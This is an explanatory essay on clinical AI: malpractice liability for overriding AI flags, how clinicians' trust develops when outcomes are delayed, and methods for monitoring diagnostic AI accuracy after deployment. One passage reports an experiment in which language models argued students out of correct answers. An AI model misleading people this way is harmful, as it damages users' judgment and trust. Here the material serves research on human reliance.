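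A later experiment changed the way the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a bleed on the CT scan, but the radiologist concluded there was none. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, while in the other he read it first without the AI and then again with it.

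Participants sided with the patient less often when there were two readings (74 of 140, or 52.9%) than when there was one (106 of 142, or 74.7%), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the result for cases without AI.

The radiologist overrode the same correct warning in both versions, and the patient suffered the same harm. Reading the scan first without the AI meant he formed his own opinion, which may be why people saw him as more careful. But a radiologist who looks twice and still dismisses a correct warning has arguably done worse. The experiment can't separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of looking first without the AI, and it doesn't cover cases where the AI also misses the bleed.

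A first reading without the AI would also give a later reviewer the clinician's independent view, so it would help both the doctor's defence and the investigation.

Experts show the effect too. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the physicians stood in for the people who would effectively decide such a case.

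In the case, a doctor gave a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and participants rated the decision from 1 (least reasonable) to 7. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. US participants rated a nonstandard dose at 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. For a standard dose, the ratings were 5.45 and 5.03. Agreeing with the AI raised the rating by about 0.4 points with either dose. Among the German physicians, it raised the rating by about 0.8 points for the nonstandard dose, while the difference of 0.2 for the standard dose could be due to chance.

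These effects are modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale. The participants judged a treatment rather than a diagnosis, and they answered in 2023 and 2024, when medical AI was less familiar. In all of these experiments, people decided after reading a short summary, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses the case. The results are decent evidence that overriding an AI makes a doctor look worse, but weak evidence about how often doctors would lose in court.

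### When the clinician takes all the blame

Mock jurors in the radiology experiments could only decide for or against the radiologist. Johns Hopkins researchers whom Bettelheim quotes also looked at other parties, and found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to the belief that the human operator controls how the technology is used.

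Contracts can have the same result. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Clinicians make the final decision with nearly all diagnostic AI, so a rule like this could protect a developer even when its tool misled the doctor, and would give the developer less reason to fix the fault.

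In November 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect doctors who use an AI product as intended. It wants responsibility to fall on manufacturers and on hospitals that require doctors to use a particular tool. It gives the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to check. The argument is strong for a doctor whom the AI misled in this way, but much weaker for one who would have missed the disease anyway or never opened the output.

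*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a Shenzhen hospital's written rules, which distinguish between some of these histories. The developers, who include the hospital's own AI centre, are liable for harm from a proven design flaw, insufficient training data or a known error that they failed to fix. A clinician is liable for overriding a correct recommendation or skipping the required checks. If the AI and the clinician were both wrong, the hospital, the developers and independent experts review the case together.

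The joint review is sensible, because at first a clinician misled by the AI looks the same as one who would have missed the disease anyway. The rule on overrides is harder to defend. Nobody knows at the time whether the recommendation is correct, so the rule punishes a reasonable override whenever it turns out badly. A clinician can avoid that risk by acting on every warning, but the tool in *Real-world performance* gave an intermediate or elevated score to 36% of the women who had no cancer and no earlier surgery or biopsy clip. A radiologist who never overrode it would have to call all of them back.

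## How trust in the AI shifts when the verdict is late

A radiologist can't call back every woman the software flags or ignore the flags altogether, so they have to decide how far to trust the software. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Automation bias leads clinicians to accept too much of the AI's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) use the term automation neglect for the opposite fault, giving the output too little weight. Until the outcomes are known, a clinician has no direct way to tell which fault they are committing.

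Researchers have rarely studied how clinicians' trust in AI develops over time. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, published up to May 2025. Only two took place in real clinical settings, only one looked at changes over time, and none gave the clinicians feedback on performance. Much of the evidence on trust in AI when people don't learn the outcomes therefore comes from students and online workers.

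### Trusting a tool because it agrees

The easiest substitute for a late outcome is the clinician's own opinion. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this substitute with 301 online workers, who predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Each worker made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The first 20 cases were ones that people tend to feel sure about. Each worker got one of three models. Each model was right on 14 of these cases, but the three matched the usual human answer on 8, 14 and all 20 respectively. The workers didn't learn which answers were correct.

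The workers then saw ten harder cases, on which all three models made identical predictions. Workers whose model had agreed with them more often were more willing to switch to its answer, even when it was wrong. They also rated it as more accurate, although it wasn't. The lowest and highest agreement groups differed by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

Agreement with a model is a reasonable guide to how far to trust it if the person and the model make different mistakes, but a poor one if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a radiologist finds 75 of 100 cancers. One tool finds the same 75, so it agrees with her on all 100 and adds nothing. Another tool also finds 75, but 15 of those are cancers she misses. It agrees with her on only 70 and could help her find 90. Until those 15 patients are later diagnosed, the second tool's marks on their scans look like false alarms,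 so she would probably prefer the first tool.

Fluency and reputation also affect trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models try to talk students out of correct answers. The models succeeded 42% of the time in a conversation and 17% when they just stated an answer. In another of their experiments, participants trusted a language model 83% of the time and a human adviser 65%. Most imaging tools only show a score or a mark, so the effect of fluent argument is more relevant to tools like AI Consult that give written advice.

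Clinicians also remember particular failures. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had each used AI on chest X-rays for four years. "We've learned what it often gets wrong and check those again," said one. Radiologists can learn this way from errors they can see, such as when the AI marks a harmless scar, but not from a tumour that they and the AI both missed, at least until the patient comes back.

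Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is fine, and do so more as they come to trust the tool. If the patient turns out to be ill, the incident record shows the clinician's oversight but doesn't mention the AI. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible and would affect the errors that take longest to surface.

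### What happens when nobody reveals the answers

Jones and colleagues ran the most direct test of missing feedback, with 420 psychology students. About half of them had five conversations with a language model about science, logic and probability questions that they had already answered, while the others saw only a one-line hint. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. A random half of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against a correct answer that the student had given and felt sure about.

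| | Persuaded by a model that had been right four times | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers became much warier of the unreliable model, but without that feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment that used questions students felt unsure about, the two models were almost equally persuasive without feedback, with the reliable one persuading 90% and the unreliable one 89%.

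Feedback also made students more vulnerable to the reliable model's first error, which misled 67% of those who knew the model's record but only 38% of those who didn't. A good record is a sound reason to trust a tool more, but it also makes the occasional error more dangerous.

The students weren't clinicians, and the models were either always right or always wrong, unlike any real diagnostic tool. Jones and colleagues also varied whether students got feedback, not how late they got it. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to prompt or late feedback about an AI tool. Still, a radiologist who waits 14 months to learn an outcome is, until then, in much the same position as the students who got no feedback, and will read thousands more images in the meantime.

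### Fewer rejected flags for clots in the lung

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines a much longer record of real clinicians. It covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected clots in the lung, which 389 radiologists read at eight sites of a US hospital system between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced an AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022, and the researchers had its output for 53,880 scans. The tool showed the radiologist an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious spot if it detected a clot, and a grey marker if it didn't.

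In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags, reporting no clot where it had detected one. The rate fell to 12% by the second year and then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot despite a negative AI result in only 2–3% of cases. Around nine in ten of these patients have no clot, so two competent readers would agree on most of them anyway, and the low figure doesn't show any special trust in negative results.

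Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others accepted nearly all of them. Some of this variation is probably chance. The tool flagged about 5,700 scans, or around 30 for each of the 187 radiologists who worked in the AI period, and they rejected about 940, or five each. Five disagreements are too few for a radiologist to learn much about the tool, even with prompt news of how each one turned out.

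Most patients had no second scan that could show whether the first reading was right. Of the 35,896 whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. The percentages in the paper imply that only 26 of these patients had an AI flag that the radiologist had rejected. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both saw a clot in eight of them, and neither did in 17. In another 48 patients, only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan. On the second, neither found a clot in 26, both found one in seven, and they disagreed again in 15.

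A second scan doesn't settle whether the doctor or the AI was right about the first, because a new clot could have formed in between or treatment could have dissolved an old one. Doctors also presumably re-scanned the patients who worried them most, so eight out of 26 is not a fair estimate of the share of rejected flags that were correct.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the AI was introduced. Deaths within a year of the scan went from 11.7% to 11.8%, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would explain. This rise is poor evidence that the AI did harm, because the figures don't adjust for changes in the patients, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. The nearly unchanged one-year figure is equally poor evidence that radiologists were right to accept more flags, because most of the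 patients never had a clot.

### Learning or growing deference

The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% has two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned that flags they used to reject were often correct, or they may have come to defer to the tool and checked it less carefully. An invented example shows why the rejection rate can't distinguish between them. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans a year, of which 85 have a clot and 15 don't.

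| | Correct flags rejected (of 85) | False flags rejected (of 15) | All flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Second year, after learning | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Second year, with growing deference | 7 | 5 | 12 |

After learning, radiologists accept four false flags a year, about as many as before. If they instead defer to the AI more over time, they accept ten a year, and those patients may take blood thinners for a clot they don't have.

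If radiologists accept 18 more of every 100 flags, and the tool flags about 11% of scans, they should diagnose roughly two more clots per 100 scans, all else equal. The overall diagnosis rate varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, with no visible change over the period. That is too noisy to show whether the extra diagnoses occurred, let alone whether they were correct.

The researchers also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to see the evidence. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of flags. Radiologists who rarely looked (8% of alerts) and those who looked most (45%) both accepted 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely looked ignored the tool, while those who looked most examined its evidence and found reasons to disagree. That is a sensible guess, but each group had only about 38 radiologists, and cursor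 movement is a crude measure of attention.

Several kinds of data would separate learning from deference:

- **An independent re-reading.** A panel that doesn't know the AI's output or the radiologist's decision could re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year, including accepted ones. If radiologists had learned, they would reject fewer correct flags but just as many false ones.
- **Readings saved before the alert.** These would show whether radiologists increasingly gave up correct negative readings when a flag appeared.
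- **A record of who heard about outcomes.** Learning from outcomes should be faster among radiologists who received them, while deference could grow without any news at all.

Other changes could also have contributed. The developer improved the display during the study, so radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because the evidence was easier to see. There was also staff turnover. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the AI to reduce liability, and the mock-juror experiments suggest that radiologists have reason to worry about overriding a flag.

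In any of these cases, I would not treat a rising acceptance rate as evidence of appropriate reliance unless someone also knew which flags were correct.

### Too much trust and too little in the same people

Clinicians can rely too much and too little on the same tool. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short written cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, then immediately learned whether it was correct and won or lost points.

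Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). They trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Immediate feedback therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions. This small pilot can't show whether the feedback helped, because every participant received it. The participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not check their credentials.

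*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same two faults in medical novices in a study of lung scans. The novices went against correct AI predictions 16–23% of the time and followed wrong ones about a third of the time.

Clinicians who can't reliably tell good AI advice from bad will follow some wrong recommendations and reject some correct ones. A clinician who accepted 70% of recommendations at random would follow 70% of the wrong ones and reject 30% of the correct ones. If the clinician trusted the AI more and accepted 90% at random, they would reject only 10% of the correct ones but follow 90% of the wrong ones. To reduce both errors, the clinician has to get better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

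Clinicians who accept and reject AI advice at the same rates can appear over-reliant in one study and under-reliant in another, depending on how accurate the AI is. In Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, the AI was right only 48% of the time. At the rates observed there, clinicians given 1,000 recommendations would accept 262 wrong ones and reject 78 correct ones. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the same rates would mean accepting 10 wrong recommendations and rejecting about 160 correct ones, though clinicians would presumably behave differently with a better tool.

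Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. They relied on the AI too little, moving their estimates towards its predictions but not far enough. Very confident predictions improved their performance, while uncertain ones worsened it. The study judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, not patients' later outcomes.

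The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A suspicious reading multiplies the odds by four, and so does a positive AI result. If the two are independent, the odds become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. If the AI's result is based on the same shadow the radiologist saw, it adds nothing, and the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still be far too confident when its result matches their own reading.

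### One late miss among 200 patients

Suppose an AI tool clears 200 patients for a clinician over a few months and is wrong about four of them, so it is right 98% of the time. A year later, doctors have checked 10 of the 200, mostly because of symptoms, and found that one had the disease after all. The other three missed patients are among the 190 whom nobody has checked.

| How the clinician counts | Calculation | Apparent accuracy |
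|---|---|---|
| Unchecked patients count as correct | 199/200 | 99.5% |
| Only checked patients count | 9/10 | 90% |
| True figure | 196/200 | 98% |

The first method makes the AI look four times safer than it is, with an error rate of 0.5% instead of 2%. The second makes it look five times more dangerous than it is, because patients with symptoms are much more likely to have been missed than other patients.

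A clinician can easily switch from assuming that unchecked patients are well to counting only known outcomes. At first, nine checked patients are fine and nobody has complained about the other 191, so the AI appears perfect. Then one of the 191 returns with a serious illness that the AI missed. If the clinician now counts only the ten patients whose outcomes are known, the AI's apparent accuracy drops from 100% to 90%. The clinician may start ordering extra tests for everyone the AI clears, although it is exactly as accurate as it was the day before. Hindsight bias makes the swing worse if the missed disease now looks obvious.

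One miss should change a well-informed clinician's opinion much less. Suppose their earlier opinion was about equivalent to evidence from 100 verified patients with two errors. Adding the 10 checked patients gives three errors in 110, or 2.7%. Even that is a little too pessimistic, since doctors didn't choose the 10 at random.

Luck also affects how much clinicians trust the tool. In the example, one of the four misses came to light. If each miss has an independent 25% chance of coming to light, a clinician with four misses has a 32% chance of hearing about none (0.75⁴), a 42% chance of hearing about one, and a 26% chance of hearing about two or more. Three colleagues using the same tool on similar patients could therefore judge it flawless, acceptable and alarming, respectively.

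### When the error belongs to an old version

By the time a missed diagnosis is discovered, the hospital may have replaced the software involved. In the invented case, version 4 scored the mammogram in March, and the radiologist hears about the cancer in May of the following year. If the hospital installed version 5 that January, the radiologist may lose trust in a program that did not score the image.

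How often this happens depends on the lag and on how long each version stays in use. If the hospital uses a version for a fixed time, reads images at a steady rate and hears about every miss after the same lag, then:

share of misses reported before replacement = 1 − lag / time in use

If misses take 14 months to surface and the hospital uses each version of the software for two years, 42% (1 − 14/24) of the misses that surface while a version is in use come from that version. If the hospital updates the software every year, all of them come from earlier versions. A missed stroke that surfaces within two days would nearly always come from the current version.

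Ignoring errors by old versions would be a mistake too. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of a breast screening AI and found that the newer one did no better on interval cancers overall, although it scored some individual ones differently. The older version's misses would therefore have been a fair guide to how often the newer one misses such cancers, but a less reliable guide to which ones it misses.

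The hospital could run the current version on the old images and tell the radiologist both scores. If version 5 also gives the mammogram a 3, the miss is evidence against that version too. If it gives a 10, the developer may have fixed the problem, or may just have added this mammogram to the training data after the diagnosis. The new score can still help the radiologist decide how much to trust the current version.

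No experiment seems to have tested whether clinicians take a change of version into account. Version changes affect research too. By the time Jones and colleagues published, OpenAI had withdrawn the language model used in their first experiment.

### Accuracy reports, test cases and reading first

A pooled accuracy report combines results from many clinicians, so nobody has to judge the tool by their own few cases. If 20 clinicians each had 200 patients like those in the example, the AI would miss 80 patients in total and the hospital would hear about roughly 20 of them. Chance would usually put that number between 12 and 28, a much narrower range in relative terms than one clinician's zero to three. Pooling greatly reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't reveal the other 60 misses. A report that counted the AI as correct for every unchecked patient would still show about 99.5% accuracy.

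Lu and Yin's second experiment supports such reports. They gave 466 online workers the same tasks as before, but after the first 20 cases told them that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of those cases. Reliance then depended on the model's accuracy, and the workers' agreement with the model no longer had a significant effect. However, a hospital with late outcomes doesn't have the complete and correct figure that these workers received. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which sharing accuracy figures increased clinicians' trust, but more trust isn't necessarily more appropriate. The figures should also come from the hospital's own patients, because accuracy on one dataset is an unreliable guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data, as He, Bharos and Gadiraju point out in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*.

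A hospital could avoid the wait by having radiologists read old images from patients whose outcomes are now clear. They would use the current AI software and learn the answer immediately. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that even four cases with feedback can change how much people rely on an AI, but Choudhury and colleagues' pilot suggests that clinicians may still accept many wrong recommendations after 21.

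He and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence from medicine. Novices who had AI input while learning to read lung scans later went against correct AI predictions 16% of the time, compared with 23% for those who first used the AI in practice. They were no more likely to follow wrong predictions. This training may not work as well for experienced radiologists.

An AI that is right 98% of the time makes only four errors in 200 cases, so a short session of test cases needs extra errors if radiologists are to learn what they look like. The radiologists might then conclude that the AI is far worse than it is, so the hospital should tell them how it chose the cases and what the real error rate is. It also has to leave out any image that the developer used for training.

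The evidence for asking clinicians to record their own reading first is more mixed. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment in which people who had to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice over-relied on it less often, but Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better when the advice came first. Recording a reading also doesn't stop people from judging the AI by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin's workers did this even though they all made their own predictions first, which may even have made agreement easier to notice.

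Karraz and Shahin argue that recording a reading first gives no protection when the AI raises no alert. This is true if a hospital asks for an independent reading only on flagged images. But a screening hospital could ask for one on every image before the radiologist knows whether the AI has marked anything, so a missing mark couldn't make the first look less careful. This is harder to do with sepsis alerts, which can appear at any hour. When no alert appears, there is no particular moment for a nurse to stop and record that the patient seems well.

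## Measuring the AI's accuracy before outcomes are known

A pooled accuracy report is only as reliable as the patient outcomes it uses, and for a slow disease those take years to arrive. A hospital that wants to know this month whether its AI tool has got worse needs a substitute for the missing outcomes, and may have to arrange one itself. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

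### Radiology reports as stand-in answers

A surrogate label is a quickly available stand-in for the true outcome. For imaging tools, it is usually the radiologist's report, which the hospital has long before it knows the patient's outcome. The hospital only needs to convert the report's free text into a yes or no, which language models now do cheaply.

Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, used this method, which a hospital can use without following up patients, to check a commercial tool that detects lung clots. They used GPT-4o to label 30,678 CT scans from a US health system with 17 facilities according to whether each scan's report described a clot. Measured against these labels, the tool had a sensitivity of 86.8%, compared with 94.9% in the developer's submission to the FDA.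 Its specificity, the share of clot-free scans that it cleared, was 99.1%. Sensitivity was 99.3% for large clots that straddle the main artery to the lungs, but 72.9% for clots in the smallest branches.

A radiologist's report leaves out any clot that the radiologist missed. If the AI missed it too, the scan counts as a correct negative. Suppose 100 patients have a clot and the AI finds 80 of them. The radiologist reports 90, including 78 that the AI found. Measured against those reports, the AI's sensitivity is 78/90, or 87%, although the true figure is 80%. The eight clots that both missed are left out of the calculation, and the two that only the AI found count as false alarms.

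The radiologists in the study could also see the AI's output before they wrote their reports. Mansuri and colleagues think this probably makes the AI look more accurate than it is, because a flag can lead a radiologist to confirm a subtle clot. They consider it implausible that a negative result would lead a radiologist to dismiss a clot they had already identified. That seems right, but a negative result could still make a radiologist look less carefully and miss a clot, which would further inflate the AI's measured accuracy.

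The labels also leave out difficult scans. Mansuri and colleagues excluded 9,812 of the original 40,490 scans (24%) because the report was ambiguous or described the image quality as inadequate, so the AI's accuracy on those scans is unknown.

A later scan can provide a partial check on the AI's accuracy. The same researchers evaluated a related tool that looks for unsuspected clots on CT scans ordered for other reasons. Within 30 days, 1,225 of those patients had a dedicated scan for clots. The first report had mentioned a definite or possible clot in 91 of them, and the later scan confirmed 61. The AI had flagged 42 of the 61, or 69%. This figure does not measure how well the AI detects clots that the first radiologist overlooked, because the first report had mentioned all 61.

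### Small labelling errors, large distortions

Language models make mistakes of their own when they read reports. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 had a disease, and a diagnostic AI that was always right. In one version, the language model labelled all 1,000 correctly but also labelled 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as diseased. That makes 1,900 positive labels, and the perfect AI agrees with only 1,000 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 1,000/1,900, or 53%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 53% to a 5% error rate, but that would give 69%.)

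Labeling errors distort the AI's measured accuracy more when the disease is rarer. Suppose 50 of 10,000 women have breast cancer, and 1% of the others are wrongly labeled as having it. That adds about 100 false cases to the 50 real ones, so a perfect AI, which would flag only the real ones, would appear to find a third of the cancers.

This makes the 86.8% sensitivity in the lung clot study hard to interpret. In a check against radiologists' labels, GPT-4o identified every report of a clot but also labelled 8% of the negative reports as positive. At that rate it would have created more than 2,000 false labels in the full study, and the AI's results would have contradicted nearly all of them. The AI's results contradicted only about 430 of the positive labels, so GPT-4o's real error rate was probably far lower. But even a 1% error rate would have created about 270 false labels, enough to explain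 more than half of the AI's apparent misses. The AI's true sensitivity could therefore be well above 86.8%, or well below it because of clots that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

Newer models can reduce the extraction errors. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 reports from a public collection of chest CT scans. Its labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time. A radiologist reviewed a sample of 97 disagreements and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 72. Better extraction makes labels match the radiologist's report more closely, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the report itself.

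### Changed inputs, and a changed link

Hospitals can also check whether the AI's inputs or outputs have changed, without knowing the correct diagnoses. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried this with two commercial chest X-ray tools and old images from two NHS trusts. Their system picks out unusual images and raises an alarm if the odds that the AI reports a particular finding double or halve, after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

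The system found a small share of unusual images, mostly with quality problems that staff could fix, and the AI's outputs were largely stable. These results come from only one trust, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

FAMOS also tracks how often readers accept the AI's output. Over ten sessions in three months, acceptance stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues see the rise as a sign of growing automation bias, but with four readers at each trust and no true answers to compare against, it could equally reflect learning.

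Input checks are good at catching a new scanner or a change in the mix of patients. Dolin and colleagues call this covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their link to the disease stays the same. It may not affect accuracy. They reserve "concept drift" for cases where the inputs stay the same but their link to the disease changes.

For example, suppose a tool rates stroke risk in 10,000 dizzy patients a year, based on their age, blood pressure and symptoms. In the second year, a new recreational drug starts causing strokes in young people whom the tool rates as low-risk. The tool has no information about drug use.

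| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strokes among flagged patients | 80 | 80 |
| Strokes among the other 9,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 80/120 = 67% |

Ages, blood pressures and symptoms have the same distribution in both years, and so do the AI's outputs. The probability of disease given the inputs, P(Y|X), has changed, but the distribution of the inputs, P(X), has not. A monitor that compares only inputs and outputs therefore can't distinguish a year with 20 missed strokes from a year with 40, whatever method of comparison it uses.

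Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested the monitoring of a simple fraud detector on 590,540 online card transactions. These are not clinical data, but the problem is similar because fraud can take weeks to come to light. Solozobov trained the detector on the first month and monitored it for five more. The monitoring picked up distorted inputs in all five months. But when Solozobov left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more of the frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%, the monitoring missed the change every month.

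That result was certain in advance because nothing the monitors measured had changed. The experiment shows the logic clearly, but not how often such changes happen in medicine.

### Accuracy from the AI's own confidence

If an AI tool gives each patient a probability of disease, a hospital can estimate the tool's sensitivity by adding up the probabilities. The probabilities have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 8 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 8% have the disease.

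Suppose that in the first year of the stroke example, the 1,000 flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 8% and the other 9,000 have an average of 0.22%. The expected number of strokes is 80 in the first group and about 20 in the second, so the estimated sensitivity is 80/100. This estimate is correct, and the hospital can calculate it before knowing any outcomes.

In the second year, the AI gives the same kinds of patients the same probabilities, so its estimated accuracy stays at 80% although its true accuracy has dropped to 67%. Solozobov points out that such estimates are usually too optimistic when the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes changes, which is when a hospital most needs an accurate estimate.

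These estimates can also be wrong when only the inputs change. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos of animals and vehicles. In one set of tests with artificial changes to the data, the best method was off by 8.5 percentage points on average and the worst by 42. These are not medical images, but an error of 8.5 points could hide most of a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%.

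Many tools don't provide probabilities. The lung clot tool, for example, shows radiologists only a yes or a no. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need them. It runs a group of other models on the same scan and uses their output to judge how far to trust the commercial AI. In a test on 2,919 examinations for bleeding in the brain, the method sorted the AI's results by confidence, which could help a radiologist decide which scans deserve a closer look. But models that have learned from similar images may all miss the same kind of bleed, and their agreement would then make a wrong answer look reliable.

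### Random audits and 21,800 mammograms

To detect a changed link, the hospital needs true diagnoses for some patients, including some whom the AI cleared. In a random audit, it picks patients at random, regardless of the AI's output, to avoid verification bias. It then gives them the best available test or has experts who don't know the AI's output re-read their images. An expert panel can give its opinion within days, but this is still a surrogate label because experts can miss a faint cancer too.

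A small audit contains very few misses. Suppose the hospital gives an MRI scan to 500 of the 9,000 dizzy patients whom the AI did not flag. It can expect to find about one missed stroke in the first year and two in the second. The chance of finding none is one in three in the first year and one in ten in the second, so an audit of this size can hardly show a difference between the two years.

For breast screening, suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The standard formula is:

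cancers needed = (1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 109

The values 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. At 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, 109 cancers require about 21,800 examinations. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year would need 13 months to collect them, then up to two more years for the missed cancers to surface, for a total of up to just over three years. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75% would require about 420 cancers and 84,000 examinations.

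Checking the figures every month wouldn't solve the shortage of cancers to analyse, because a 5% risk of a false alarm at each check adds up quickly. Some statistical tests allow for repeated checks, but they don't increase the number of cancers in the data.

Lung clots, by contrast, are common enough to collect quickly. In the study by Mansuri and colleagues, about 11% of scans had a clot according to the radiologist's report, so 109 clots require only about 1,000 scans, which that health system performs in less than a month. Getting correct labels is harder. Mansuri and colleagues did not have experts re-read the scans on which the AI and the report disagreed (about 670, by their percentages), which they considered infeasible at that scale. They also argue that a single extra reader would not settle the subtle cases, because radiologists often disagree about them. Even a full panel would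 not find clots that both the radiologist and the AI had missed if it reviewed only the disagreements.

A hospital can estimate the AI's accuracy more precisely from a small audit by combining it with surrogate labels. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops this approach for sensitivity and related measures. In its simplest form, the hospital calculates an estimate from surrogate labels for all patients, uses the audited patients to measure how far those labels are off, and corrects the estimate. The more accurate the surrogate labels are, the more precise the result. The paper tests the method on simulated data and wine ratings, so its value in a hospital is still unproven. The method can't do much for a hospital whose audit contains no cases the AI missed.

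### When a correct alert looks wrong

Even a known outcome can be misleading if it is an altered outcome, one that differs from what would have happened without the AI because clinicians acted on its advice. This matters less for a disease that is already present, because a biopsy that finds cancer confirms the AI's mark whatever treatment follows. But some tools warn of an event that clinicians can still prevent, such as septic shock. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient recovers, the record shows an alert and no septic shock, just as it would after a false alarm.

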